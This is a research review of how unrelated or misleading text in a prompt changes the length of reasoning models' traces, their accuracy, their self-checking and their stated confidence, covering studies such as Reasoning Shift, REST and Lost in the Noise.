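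The models don't seem to have misunderstood the task, either. The Qwen3-32B traces that the researchers read mentioned the plays only briefly and dismissively. In one, the model considered whether its maths problem came from *Coriolanus*, decided that it didn't, and carried on.

Surrounding text shortens output most when a model writes a reasoning trace. Qwen3.5-27B can answer with or without one. On MATH-500, the Shakespeare text cut its average trace by 53%, from 8,003 tokens to 3,762. With reasoning switched off, the text cut its average response by 19%, from 1,664 tokens to 1,348.

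The published training stages of Olmo 3 show that the shortening appeared as soon as the model had learned to write long traces, and that later training reduced it but did not remove it. The version that had only learned to imitate long traces wrote 29% to 40% less on MATH-500 when the researchers added other text, an earlier turn or a second problem. The final reasoning version, after two more stages of training, wrote 22% to 24% less, and its accuracy fell from 95.2% to between 92.1% and 93.2%. Olmo's ordinary chat version instead wrote 18% to 26% more in the same conditions.

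Most of the lost accuracy was on medium and hard problems, which lost disproportionately more than easy ones. The researchers had Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b attempt 30 IMOAnswerBench problems, each 50 times alone and 50 times after the Shakespeare, and sorted the problems by how accurately the models answered them alone. Sorting this way can mislead, because a problem may land in the hard group through bad luck and look easier when the model tries again. That would have hidden some of the loss on hard problems, so it can't have produced the result.

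The results on code are similar. On 1,055 problems from LiveCodeBench, Qwen3.5-27B's traces shrank from 22,837 tokens to 6,222 in the multi-turn condition, and its accuracy fell from 87% to 81%. gpt-oss-120b's traces were 42% shorter, and its accuracy fell from 89% to 83%. Long unrelated text shortened the two models' traces by 24% and 33%, respectively, but lowered their accuracy by only 2 and 1 percentage points.

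Shorter reasoning may be only part of what goes wrong with long inputs. Rodionov and colleagues cite *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du et al., 2025), which found that performance can fall even when the model retrieves the relevant passage perfectly, and even when it can attend only to the relevant tokens. Failed retrieval, the usual explanation, also doesn't explain the losses in *Reasoning Shift* well, because the problem came right after the plays and the model evidently knew which part of the prompt to answer.

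### Several problems in one prompt

The two-problem condition was the most damaging one in maths. *REST*, an earlier study by Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025), tested a more extreme version on many more models. It put up to 12 problems from seven existing benchmarks in one prompt and asked 34 models to answer them one by one. Each prompt contains a fixed number of consecutive questions from a benchmark and starts one question later than the previous prompt, wrapping round at the end. With four questions and two per prompt, the prompts are 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 1. Every question therefore appears once in each position, so none has an overall advantage from coming first.

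Accuracy is the average share of right answers per prompt:

Acc(*s*) = (1/*N*) × sum over prompts *i* of [ (1/*s*) × sum over positions *j* of *c<sub>ij</sub>* ]

Here *c<sub>ij</sub>* is 1 if the model correctly answers the question in position *j* of prompt *i*, and 0 otherwise. Pan and colleagues calculated this for four values of *s* and averaged the results. The table shows accuracy on single questions and then this average for DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output:

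| Problem set | Questions per prompt | DeepSeek-R1 | Distilled Qwen 32B | Distilled Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3 to 12 | 96.2% → 96.2% | 95.5% → 95.5% | 89.5% → 89.1% |
| MATH-500 | 3 to 9 | 97.0% → 92.1% | 94.6% → 89.0% | 93.0% → 66.8% |
| AMC 2023 | 3 to 9 | 93.8% → 81.8% | 94.8% → 86.2% | 87.5% → 36.1% |
| AIME 2024 | 2 to 5 | 81.7% → 52.5% | 72.9% → 52.5% | 54.2% → 16.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 2 to 5 | 68.8% → 37.2% | 51.7% → 33.8% | 35.4% → 11.4% |
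| GPQA-Diamond | 2 to 5 | 70.2% → 64.6% | 60.1% → 53.7% | 51.0% → 31.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | 2 to 5 | 63.4% → 40.8% | 55.6% → 26.7% | 37.6% → 2.9% |

All three models could answer a dozen grade-school problems in one prompt with almost no loss of accuracy, but R1's accuracy fell 29 points on the 2024 AIME with at most five problems per prompt. *Reasoning Shift* also found that other text lowers a model's accuracy more on harder problems.

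Scores on single problems also poorly predicted which model would stay accurate when a prompt contained several. On MATH-500, the two Qwen models were less than 2 points apart when they answered one question at a time and 22 points apart when they answered several. Further training can widen the gap between the two kinds of score. AReaL-boba-RL-7B, a version of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model given more reinforcement learning, scored 95.0% on single MATH-500 questions, 2 points above the original model. With several questions per prompt, it scored 60.8%, 6 points below the original.

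### Too much reasoning or too little

Pan and colleagues identify overthinking, or writing long, redundant reasoning even for fairly simple questions, as a key factor in these losses. However, the models in *Reasoning Shift* wrote less per problem when they had two problems to solve. The two studies therefore appear to point to opposite causes, too much reasoning and too little.

There is decent evidence for overthinking. Pan and colleagues split responses to the 2024 AIME by question and counted the reasoning tokens for each. The distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen used a large share of its tokens on the first question, while models that did better, including R1, reasoned more briefly on it. Models trained to reason concisely also lost less accuracy when a prompt contained several questions. On single MATH-500 questions, one of these models, Efficient-R1-7B, scored 88.2%, and the Qwen model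 it came from scored 93.0%. With nine questions per prompt, Efficient-R1-7B scored 66.0% and the Qwen model 49.4%. Accuracy was also higher when the easy questions came first, perhaps because a hard opening question sets off long reasoning that interferes with the rest.

*REST* and *Reasoning Shift* disagree partly because *REST* compares models with one another, whereas *Reasoning Shift* compares each model with itself. A small model could reason too long on the first question by R1's standards and still write less per question than it would if each question came alone. The stronger models in *REST* also tended to shorten their reasoning on the first question when more questions followed, much as the models in *Reasoning Shift* did. *REST* describes this as a useful skill, "adaptive reasoning effort allocation". But R1's score on the 2024 AIME still fell by 29 points, so it can't have allocated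 its effort very well.

The two accounts do make different predictions about the first of two problems. If the main trouble is that a model lavishes effort on the first problem and neglects the second, the first should be nearly as accurate as it is alone. In *REST*, questions in early positions did do better than later ones. But Rodionov and colleagues also report accuracy by position for four models on IMOAnswerBench, and there even the first problem fared a good deal worse than it did alone:

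| Model | Accuracy lost on the first problem | Accuracy lost on the second problem |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 7.7 points | 16.5 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10.0 points | 9.5 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.5 points | 17.0 points |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6.8 points | 12.8 points |

For Qwen and Kimi, accuracy fell considerably more on the second problem than on the first, so Pan's explanation remains possible for them. For gpt-oss-120b and Gemini, the order made little or no difference overall. But on LiveCodeBench, gpt-oss-120b solved 86% of the second problems and 51% of the first, the opposite of what we would expect from overthinking. A gap this large might mean the model often left out its first solution or put it in the wrong place, but the study doesn't explain it.

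Pan and colleagues also suggest that long reasoning on early questions leaves too few tokens for later ones. But they found that raising the output limit from 32,000 tokens to 128,000 made a negligible difference, which is evidence against this as a general explanation. The output limit was more of a problem for weaker models. In Light-R1-7B's answers to the 2024 AIME, endless repetition and cut-off output together made up 48.9% of the errors.

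R1 often skipped questions, typically answering the first and ignoring the rest. These failures don't reflect too much reasoning or too little checking, because the model never attempted the skipped questions. Skipping also makes the token counts in *Reasoning Shift* harder to interpret. The paper halves the total for two problems, so a low average could mean that the model reasoned briefly about both, or fully about one and barely at all about the other.

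The two studies' findings are compatible. Small models can waste tokens on the first question, larger ones can stop early or skip questions, and either failure lowers accuracy mainly on hard problems. To find out which failure matters more in a given model, researchers would need token counts and labels for checking, both for questions presented alone and for questions at each position in a group. Neither study has all of these.

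### Text that resembles the question

The Shakespeare was easy to ignore, but text that seems to belong to the question can have the opposite effect on the length of reasoning. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) found this with very easy counting questions. In an example from a 2025 post of the same title by Benton, Perez and aryopg, a person has an apple and an orange, and a friend's riddle gives a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious and a navel orange. The model has to calculate how many fruits there are, and the correct answer is 2.

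Gema and colleagues wrote 2,500 questions of this kind with one to five misleading statements about numbers, and another 2,500 with snippets of Python code. The answer was always 2. As they added misleading statements, the models wrote longer traces and made more mistakes, although the question was no harder. In these traces, a model would start on the irrelevant details, consider the simple answer, then return to the details and try to use them all.

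The researchers tested how accuracy changed with reasoning length in two ways. In one test, they specified how much the models should reason. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to around 85% to 90% as they asked for more, and to about 80% with the Python snippets. In the other, they let each model choose its own length, collected five responses per question and ranked them from shortest to longest. With five misleading statements, R1 was right in about 70% of its shortest responses and 30% of its longest. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 varied less in both tests.

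The first test is better evidence that longer reasoning causes errors, because the researchers changed the length. R1's drop appeared only in the second test, where the model may have written more because it was already confused.

Irrelevant statements alone don't always make models less accurate as they reason for longer. Accuracy held steady on GSM-IC, a set of grade-school problems with irrelevant sentences added. Gema and colleagues suspected that some phrasings lead models to treat a problem as hard, so they disguised trivial questions as famous puzzles. One states that in a room of *n* people there is a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Models recognised the birthday paradox and tried to apply its mathematics. When the researchers asked for a set amount of reasoning and added more irrelevant material, accuracy tended to rise, most of all for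 o3. This is probably because the additions made the famous puzzle harder to recognise.

Additional text can also improve accuracy. In another task, models predicted students' grades from details of their lives. Study hours were the best predictor in the data, with a correlation of 0.73. But as Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress. When the prompt included 8 or 16 other students with their grades, every model's predictions became more accurate, and Opus kept relying on study hours however long it reasoned.

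In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) compared unrelated and similar-looking text in one experiment. They gave seven reasoning models 2,766 questions from 11 datasets in four forms: alone, after random documents, after random chat histories, and after a "hard negative", a passage that resembles the question but contains nothing useful. For the maths and science questions, another model wrote the hard negatives, and the researchers removed any that changed or gave away the answer.

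The largest drop in the paper is about 80%, for a small model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. That figure needs some care because the researchers combined the 11 scores with a harmonic mean, which a single very low score can drag down, and this model scored just 0.8% on one customer-service task. With an ordinary average, its score falls from about 48% to 27%, a relative drop of about 45%, which is still severe.

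The scores on individual datasets are easier to interpret. On the 2025 AIME, random documents and chats lowered the accuracy of all seven models by 4 to 23 points, which supports the finding in *Reasoning Shift* that plainly unrelated text does harm. But the size of the effect sometimes differs between the two studies. gpt-oss-120b scored about 78% on GPQA-Diamond in both when the questions stood alone. Shakespeare reduced its score to 57.6% in *Reasoning Shift*, while in the other study random documents reduced it to 75.3% and unrelated chats to 65.9%. The studies also differed in the length of the added text and in how they scored answers, so it's unclear which difference is responsible.

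Similar-looking passages usually reduced accuracy the most. With them, a newer version of R1 fell from 76.0% to 41.4% on the AIME, compared with roughly 70% after unrelated text. But gpt-oss-120b fell only from 93.0% to 90.0%, a smaller drop than random documents caused.

Lee and colleagues then sorted the added texts by how closely they resembled the question. Closer resemblance was associated with longer traces and lower accuracy, while longer added texts were associated with slightly shorter output. This largely reconciles the two sets of findings, because the net effect on reasoning length depends on whether the added text's resemblance to the question or its length has the stronger influence.

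The additional reasoning didn't help. When the researchers ranked five answers to each question by length, as Gema and colleagues had, longer answers were less accurate on every dataset they tested with hard negatives, although they had been more accurate on two of the same datasets without hard negatives. The models also became less certain as the researchers added up to ten such passages, as shown by a rise in output entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. *Reasoning Shift* reports higher stated confidence with unrelated text, so the two kinds of text also seem to affect uncertainty in opposite ways.

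### Unhelpful thoughts in the trace itself

Misleading text can also appear in the reasoning trace, and the model may continue from it as though it were its own work. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* by writing the start of a trace and having the model continue it. The four kinds of unhelpful beginning were empty rambling, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered version of the right question, and reasoning about the right question with mistakes that led to a wrong answer.

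The researchers first showed models these passages and asked whether they were helpful. Five models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, all trained on R1's output, generally recognised rambling and unrelated passages, and the large models identified the unrelated ones almost perfectly. They were much worse at spotting wrong solutions. But when the researchers put the same passages at the start of the models' own reasoning traces, accuracy fell for every kind, as the models could fail to abandon even passages they were able to recognise as useless. In the worst case, a model lost 92% of its original accuracy.

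Larger models were better at recognising unhelpful passages but often worse at recovering from them. When the reasoning trace began with the first tenth of an unrelated passage, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest. Two other families of models showed the same tendency.

To see what had gone wrong, they read 30 failed traces by the 70-billion-parameter model. In 28 of them, the model had continued in the style of the unrelated passage. In 29, it re-examined its reasoning at least once, but it checked only the steps of the wrong problem and never noticed that it was solving the wrong one. A count of words such as "wait" would have recorded self-checking in nearly all of these failures. In 30 successful traces, the model noticed the mismatch in 16, returned to the right question only in its final response in 9, and made a lucky guess in the other 5.

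Explicit reminders had limited success. Instructing the models to look for and correct mistakes changed accuracy by −5 to +2 points. Ending the inserted passage with "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points when the passage was a wrong solution or a complete solution to the altered question, and by 2 to 13 points with other passages. Even after the larger gains, accuracy with those two kinds of passage was at most about half of the models' normal accuracy.

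This test is harsher than putting text in the prompt because the researchers chose the model's first steps. But something similar could happen in ordinary use when a model searches the web or runs code partway through its reasoning and the results become part of the trace.

### Which contexts shorten reasoning and which lengthen it

For the kinds of surrounding text where these studies measured length, the effects on reasoning models are as follows:

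| Surrounding text | Effect on the trace | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Long text that is plainly unrelated | Shorter, increasingly so as the text grows | Little change to a large loss, mostly on harder problems |
| Mathematical lemmas not chosen for the problem | Shorter, by about as much | About the same loss as with unrelated text |
| An earlier, unrelated turn | Usually much shorter, but nearly unchanged for Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2 Thinking on IMOAnswerBench | Usually a small loss |
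| Other problems in the same message | Shorter per problem on average, sometimes with too much spent on the first | Large losses on hard problems, almost none on easy ones |
| Text that resembles the question but doesn't help | Longer | Usually a loss, often a large one |

Every kind of surrounding text changed the length of reasoning in at least one model. The closest to an exception was the earlier turn on IMOAnswerBench, where Gemini's traces were 6% shorter and Kimi's 3% longer, but Qwen's were 40% shorter. On GPQA-Diamond, even Gemini and Kimi wrote far less in the second turn. So whether a trace shrinks depends on the combination of model, task and surrounding text, and testing one combination may not predict the result for another.

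The lemmas do not fit easily with the results from *Lost in the Noise*. They resemble an olympiad problem much more than *Coriolanus* does, so those results might suggest longer traces. The difference may be because the lemmas shared only the general subject, while Lee and colleagues' passages echoed the details of a particular question. The models may also have taken the "Old data" labels to mean that they could disregard the lemmas. An experiment that varied length, resemblance and labelling separately would help settle this.

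Real prompts often combine several kinds of text. When Lee and colleagues mixed random documents, chats and hard negatives while keeping the total length fixed, accuracy fell further than with any one kind alone. An unrelated chat lowered accuracy most when it came after the question, because models tended to respond to the last message instead. Lee and colleagues also tested the models as agents with tools such as a calculator and a document search. The agents did better than the same models without tools on clean prompts, but worse when any of the three kinds of text was added. They relied on misleading passages, carried wrong ideas from one step to the next and ran further searches that brought in more irrelevant text.

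## Why a model stops checking sooner in a longer context

A reasoning model ends its trace by writing a special end marker, then gives its answer. At every step, the model assigns a probability to this marker and to alternatives such as "But let me check". *ThinkBrake* (2025), a method for cutting reasoning short, uses the gap between the marker's probability and that of the most likely other token, based on the intuition that this gap narrows as useful reasoning runs out. Anything in the prompt can shift these probabilities, even text the model has already dismissed as irrelevant.

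Rodionov and colleagues examined the decision to stop in traces that three models wrote for MATH-500. The table splits the average trace at the first candidate answer:

| Model | Setting | Whole trace | Up to first candidate | After it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Alone | 3,421 | 797 | 2,624 |
| | After Shakespeare | 2,375 | 698 | 1,677 |
| | Second turn | 2,825 | 753 | 2,072 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Alone | 4,689 | 574 | 4,115 |
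| | After Shakespeare | 2,545 | 516 | 2,029 |
| | Second turn | 3,017 | 533 | 2,484 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Alone | 1,929 | 656 | 1,273 |
| | After Shakespeare | 1,227 | 638 | 589 |
| | Second turn | 1,391 | 649 | 742 |

With the Shakespeare text in the prompt, Qwen3-32B wrote 12% fewer tokens before its first candidate answer (698 instead of 797) and 36% fewer after it (1,677 instead of 2,624). About 90% of the total reduction of 1,046 tokens therefore came after the model already had an answer. The difference between the two percentages was larger for the other two models. Qwen3.5-27B wrote 10% less before its first candidate and 51% less after it, and Gemma wrote 3% less before and 54% less after.

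The researchers also labelled the sentences in 500 of Qwen3-32B's traces per setting by function and counted how often each function followed another. A sentence that stated a final answer ended the trace 57% of the time when the problem stood alone and 68% of the time when it came after the Shakespeare text. No other transition between functions changed as much.

We can roughly estimate the effect of this difference by assuming that every stated answer has the same chance *p* of ending the trace. The model would then state an answer (1 − *p*)/*p* more times, on average, after the first. This average is 0.75 for the problem alone and 0.47 after the Shakespeare, a fall of 38%, which is close to the 36% fall in tokens. The match may be partly luck. The "final answer" label probably covers only the more formal statements of an answer, since *First Try Matters* counted 6.9 candidate answers per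 trace for a smaller Qwen3 model on the same problems.

### The same trace in different contexts

A trace written after 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare might end early because of the Shakespeare, or because the model happened to take a tidier route to its answer and had less to doubt. To separate these possibilities, Rodionov and colleagues regenerated the ends of finished Qwen3-32B traces that the model had written with other material in the prompt. They deleted the last 64 tokens of each trace and put the rest after three different prompts, which contained the problem with no added text, with 128 tokens of Shakespeare or with 16,000. They then counted how many traces ended within the next 64 tokens and how many contained words typical of doubt or checking:

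| Text added to the prompt | Trace ended | "Wait" | "Alternatively" | "But" | "Maybe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 11% | 17% | 46% | 23% |
| 128 tokens | 26% | 10% | 11% | 38% | 17% |
| 16,000 tokens | 46% | 5% | 5% | 20% | 9% |

One problem is to find how many positive divisors 196 has. At the cut, the model had essentially settled on 9. With no added text, it confirmed the 9 and proposed to check once more. With 128 added tokens, it looked for another way to check, and with 16,000 it wrote up the final answer. The model had the same calculations in its context each time, so those calculations can't explain why the endings differed.

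The choice of traces may exaggerate the effect, however. They all came from runs with other material in the prompt, and the researchers cut them where those runs were about to end. This favours places where added material makes the model likely to stop. The tests on the other two models help here, because they include traces that the models wrote for the problem alone, where any such bias should work in the opposite direction. The percentages below are the shares of those traces that ended within the new 64 tokens:

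| Model | No added text | After Shakespeare | After one earlier turn | After four earlier turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 12.2% | 14.8% | 18.8% | 28.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 35.0% | 35.5% | 56.8% | 60.7% |

Earlier turns clearly made both models stop sooner. The evidence for the Shakespeare text is much weaker. Gemma ended about as often with the text as without it, including on traces it had originally written after the text (16.1% in both cases). Yet the same text had halved how much Gemma wrote after its first candidate answer. The text must therefore have affected Gemma's traces mostly before the last 64 tokens, for instance by leading it to skip a check much earlier.

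Whether the model stops also depends on what it has already written in the trace. With only the problem in the prompt, Qwen3.5-27B ended 12.2% of the traces it had written for the problem alone, but only 3.1% of those it had written after the Shakespeare plays. The second group probably contained less checking at the point where they were cut, which would explain why the model continued them more often.

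### More confidence in the same reasoning

People who feel sure of an answer check it less, so Rodionov and colleagues tested whether added text also raises a model's stated confidence. They again removed the last 64 tokens of Qwen3-32B's traces, then inserted a passage in which the model rates its partial solution on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The model nearly always chose one of the top two steps, which stand for an 80–90% and a 90–100% chance of being right. The table gives the share of traces that received the top rating:

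| Trace originally written | Rated with no added text | With 128 tokens | With 16,000 tokens | After an earlier turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the problem alone | 62.0% | 68.0% | 90.4% | 78.4% |
| After Shakespeare | 41.2% | 48.2% | 85.4% | 64.4% |
| After an earlier turn | 46.8% | 55.5% | 86.7% | 70.5% |

Every kind of added text raised the share of traces that got the top rating, no matter where the trace came from. This was already true halfway through the reasoning. At that point, 38.0% of the traces written for the problem alone got the top rating with no added text, and 57.8% did with 16,000 tokens of it.

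The change from 62.0% to 90.4% is mostly a move between neighbouring confidence steps. If we count the top two steps as 95% and 85%, average confidence rises only from about 91% to 94%. When the researchers asked for a number from 0 to 99 instead, the model usually chose 98 or 99, and the share of 99s rose from 85.9% to 90.4%. The difference is statistically reliable, but it's harder to say whether such a small change in the stated number reflects a change large enough to stop a model from checking.

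The higher confidence may also be justified. The researchers compared ratings between contexts but did not test calibration, so it is unclear which ratings were more accurate. In *First Try Matters*, Qwen3-8B, a smaller relative, was right on 97.4% of MATH-500 problems. If Qwen3-32B is about as accurate, "Almost certain" was the appropriate rating for most of these traces, and the added text may have made a slightly underconfident model better calibrated on average. The added text would do harm if it also raised the ratings of wrong solutions, because the model needs to keep checking those.

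There is better evidence on the separate question of whether confidence can affect what a model does. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with a fifth option, to abstain. They took the difference between the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally at each token) on 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, then added it to or subtracted it from the activations on new questions. Abstention fell from 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence, while accuracy on the questions the model answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

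This is a direct intervention, so unlike a correlation, it supports a causal claim. But part of the result may come from how the researchers defined high confidence. They defined it as a large gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining, so the difference they added could partly encode a preference for answering. Based on a statistical analysis, they attribute about two thirds of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the answers, and about a quarter to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a choice. Abstaining on a multiple-choice question also differs from ending a long trace, where the model repeatedly decides whether to stop.

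*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing self-checking. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions without a reasoning trace, judged each answer and then tried again. It rejected 32% of its wrong answers and 2% of its right ones. It changed almost all of the wrong answers it had rejected, and roughly 30% to 40% of its changes were successful. The confidence it had stated in a wrong answer before judging it predicted fairly well whether it would reject that answer, so if added text raises confidence in wrong answers too, we would expect the model to detect fewer of them. Stated confidence did not predict which errors the model could correct. The researchers suggest that the same internal signals may trigger backtracking in reasoning models, but they did not test this.

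The rating prompt in *Reasoning Shift* comes from a third study by the same group, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026). It found that a model assesses its answer as it finishes writing it, before it is asked for a rating. When the researchers replaced the activations just after a high-confidence answer with those from a low-confidence one, the model gave a lower rating, although the question and answer stayed the same. Stated confidence therefore draws on a signal the model has already computed, and that signal could be available when the model either stops or continues reasoning.

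Other work suggests that the stated rating may not directly reflect that signal. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models represent how likely they are to be right along one direction in their activations and the confidence they state along another, nearly unrelated direction. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces much of the inflation in stated confidence to a small group of components that respond very little to whether the answer is correct. The Shakespeare text could conceivably raise the rating by acting on those components, without affecting the model's underlying estimate or its decision to stop.

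### Forcing another check

If a model stops too soon, making it continue should recover the lost accuracy. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced a simple way to do this, adding "Wait" whenever the model would otherwise end its reasoning. This raised the 2024 AIME score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on 1,000 example traces, from 50% to 57%, or about two more problems out of 30. The method isn't very dependable, though. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that the same model improved after the fourth "Wait" and got worse after the fifth.

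Rodionov and colleagues applied the idea to traces that two models had written for the olympiad problems of IMOAnswerBench after the Shakespeare text. At the end of the reasoning they added "Wait, let's check everything again." In one version the plays stayed in the prompt while the model continued, and in the other the researchers removed them. Each cell gives accuracy and the average number of reasoning tokens, including those before the forced check:

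| Condition | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare, no forced check | 67.0% / 6,252 | 67.8% / 16,415 |
| Forced check, Shakespeare kept | 68.3% / 8,058 | 68.5% / 18,191 |
| Forced check, Shakespeare removed | 71.8% / 10,301 | 69.3% / 19,865 |
| Problem alone from the start | 72.7% / 9,240 | 74.5% / 28,771 |

The forced check helped both models, and it helped more when the plays were removed. Without the plays, Gemma recovered 4.8 of the 5.7 points it had lost, compared with 1.3 points when they stayed. Qwen recovered 1.5 of its 6.7 points, compared with 0.7. On the benchmark's 400 problems, removing the plays made a difference of 14 problems for Gemma and about three for Qwen, and Qwen's difference could easily be chance.

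The researchers conclude that irrelevant context makes the checks themselves less effective, but much of the effect may come from the models checking for less time. Removing the plays roughly doubled the length of the extra reasoning, from about 1,800 tokens to 4,000 for Gemma and from 1,800 to 3,500 for Qwen. Qwen gained about 0.4 points per thousand extra tokens with or without the plays, so there is no sign that the plays made each token of its checking less effective. Gemma gained 0.7 points per thousand tokens with the plays and 1.2 without, which hints at a real loss of quality, but the data are too noisy to be sure.

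### Inflated confidence, learned lengths or weaker computation

The results so far fit the explanation that added text makes a model more confident, and that this confidence makes it stop sooner. In Qwen3-32B, the share of top confidence ratings and the share of finished traces both rose with the amount of Shakespeare in the prompt. The misleading passages in *Lost in the Noise*, by contrast, made models less certain and lengthened their reasoning. But a model that is about to stop for some other reason might also rate its confidence highly, because text that precedes a final answer tends to sound sure. Researchers could test this by lowering a model's internal confidence while keeping the plays in the prompt, then seeing whether it resumes checking. None of these studies did that with a reasoning trace.

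Alternatively, the model may have learned how long to reason from training mostly on short prompts, and may misjudge the length when a prompt looks unfamiliar. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, found that something like a planned length exists before the reasoning starts. They could predict the length of a reasoning trace from the model's activations on a maths question, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.84 with the actual lengths.

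Sheng and colleagues also found that activations on hard and easy questions differed along a single direction, and that the difference grew with difficulty. Subtracting some of this difference made the traces shorter and less accurate, while adding a little made them longer and sometimes more accurate. These adjustments worked at least partly by changing the end marker's score. If a long prompt shifted a model's activations towards those of an easy question, the model would stop reasoning early even if it had understood everything in the prompt. The researchers used ordinary maths questions, so whether long prompts cause this shift is still a guess.

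Several findings fit the idea that a model learns how long its reasoning should be. In Olmo 3, the shortening was present as soon as the model had learned to imitate long traces. After Rodionov and colleagues fine-tuned it on examples with irrelevant text added, its traces stayed close to their normal length, though it still lost accuracy. *Budget Internalization* (2026) also reports that reinforcement learning with a fixed token budget made a model more accurate within that budget but less able to benefit from a larger one. Forcing the model to continue with "Wait" made it write more but didn't restore the benefit.

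A learned length explains short traces well, but it explains less well why accuracy stays lower even when the traces return to their usual length. Long inputs may also weaken the computation itself. The main evidence for this comes from *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025), which placed filler between the description of a problem and the question, and tested separately whether the model could repeat the problem word for word. With 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama-3.1-8B could still repeat 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge questions, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%.

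Even blank spaces could lower accuracy. In one example, the problem stated that x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, and 25,000 spaces followed. The model correctly worked out that x2 equals 100, then wrote that it couldn't find x3 because it didn't have the value of x2. Accuracy also fell when the researchers hid the filler from the model, so that only the distance between the description and the question had changed. It fell again when they put the description right before the question, a layout closer to the one in *Reasoning Shift*.

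These were older chat models, and the effect varied widely. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on grade-school maths while a Gemini model gained 6. A reasoning model that restates the problem in its trace may be less vulnerable, since it then has a recent copy nearby. Weaker computation and early stopping may also have a common source, since a model that detects fewer signs of error in its own work would be less likely to continue checking.

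### Why accuracy falls further than the lost checks would predict

Late checks rarely change an answer, yet after the Shakespeare text most models lost more accuracy on IMOAnswerBench than such checks usually add. This may be partly because the evidence comes from different problems. Rodionov and colleagues located the missing tokens on MATH-500, where Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer less than a quarter of the way through the trace. The large accuracy losses were on olympiad problems, for which the paper doesn't report where candidate answers appeared. On hard problems, models usually spend most of the trace reaching a first answer. In Qwen3-8B's traces for the two AIME sets, for example, only about a quarter of the tokens came after the first candidate.

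If Qwen3.5-27B divides its traces for olympiad problems in a similar way, around 7,000 of its 28,771 tokens come after the first candidate answer. It wrote 12,356 fewer tokens when the problem came after the Shakespeare text. Dropping every late check would therefore explain only a little more than half of the reduction, and the rest would have to come from the reasoning before the first answer. The proportions in this estimate come from a different model and benchmark, but they would have to be very inaccurate for late checks to explain the whole reduction. The first answer may therefore be worse on these problems, because the model tried fewer approaches or skipped checks before reaching it.

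The final accuracy of a model depends on both parts of the trace:

final accuracy = *a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*dr*

Here *a* is the accuracy of the first candidate, *s* the share of correct candidates that later reasoning makes wrong, *d* the error detection rate and *r* the repair rate. A hypothetical model with *a* = 70%, *s* = 0, *d* = 40% and *r* = 40% has a final accuracy of 70% + 30% × 0.16, or 74.8%. If added text stopped all its late checks, its accuracy would fall by 4.8 points. If the text instead lowered *a* to 60% and left the checks as good as before, its accuracy would fall by 8.4 points.

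Comparing the accuracy of the first candidate on hard problems, with and without the added text, would decide between these possibilities. Researchers could also swap the context partway through, by letting a model reason up to its first candidate with the Shakespeare in the prompt and finish without it, and the other way round. If the loss appeared mainly when the plays were there at the start, the cause would be the reasoning that leads to the first answer, either because it was too short or because the computation was weaker. If the loss appeared mainly when they were there at the end, the cause would be missing or weaker checks, and researchers could use the detection and repair rates to determine which. The forced "Wait" experiment also swaps the context, but only after the model has decided to stop, when the first answer and most of the checking are already in the trace.

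## How well agents check their own work

A model that solves a maths problem in text can check its answer only by reasoning about it again. An agent can run the program it has written, open a file or query a server, and the result doesn't depend on the model's memory or arithmetic. We might therefore expect agents to catch more of their own mistakes. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, tested this with ten models on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal. (They also propose a way to train better checking, which a later section covers.)

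### Finding and grading the first solution

Each model attempted every task three times, which produced 2,669 usable trajectories. Three judge models read each trajectory without seeing its final grade. They marked the command after which the agent first had something complete enough to submit, correct or not. A plan or a half-written program did not count.

The judges recorded whether the agent went on to gather evidence about this first solution. If it did, they labelled the evidence as showing an error, showing no error or being unusable, for example because a command timed out. The researchers generally took the majority label. To grade the first solution, they started a fresh copy of the environment, replayed the agent's commands up to the marked point and ran the benchmark's official tests. This gave a valid grade for 98% of the 2,549 replayed trajectories.

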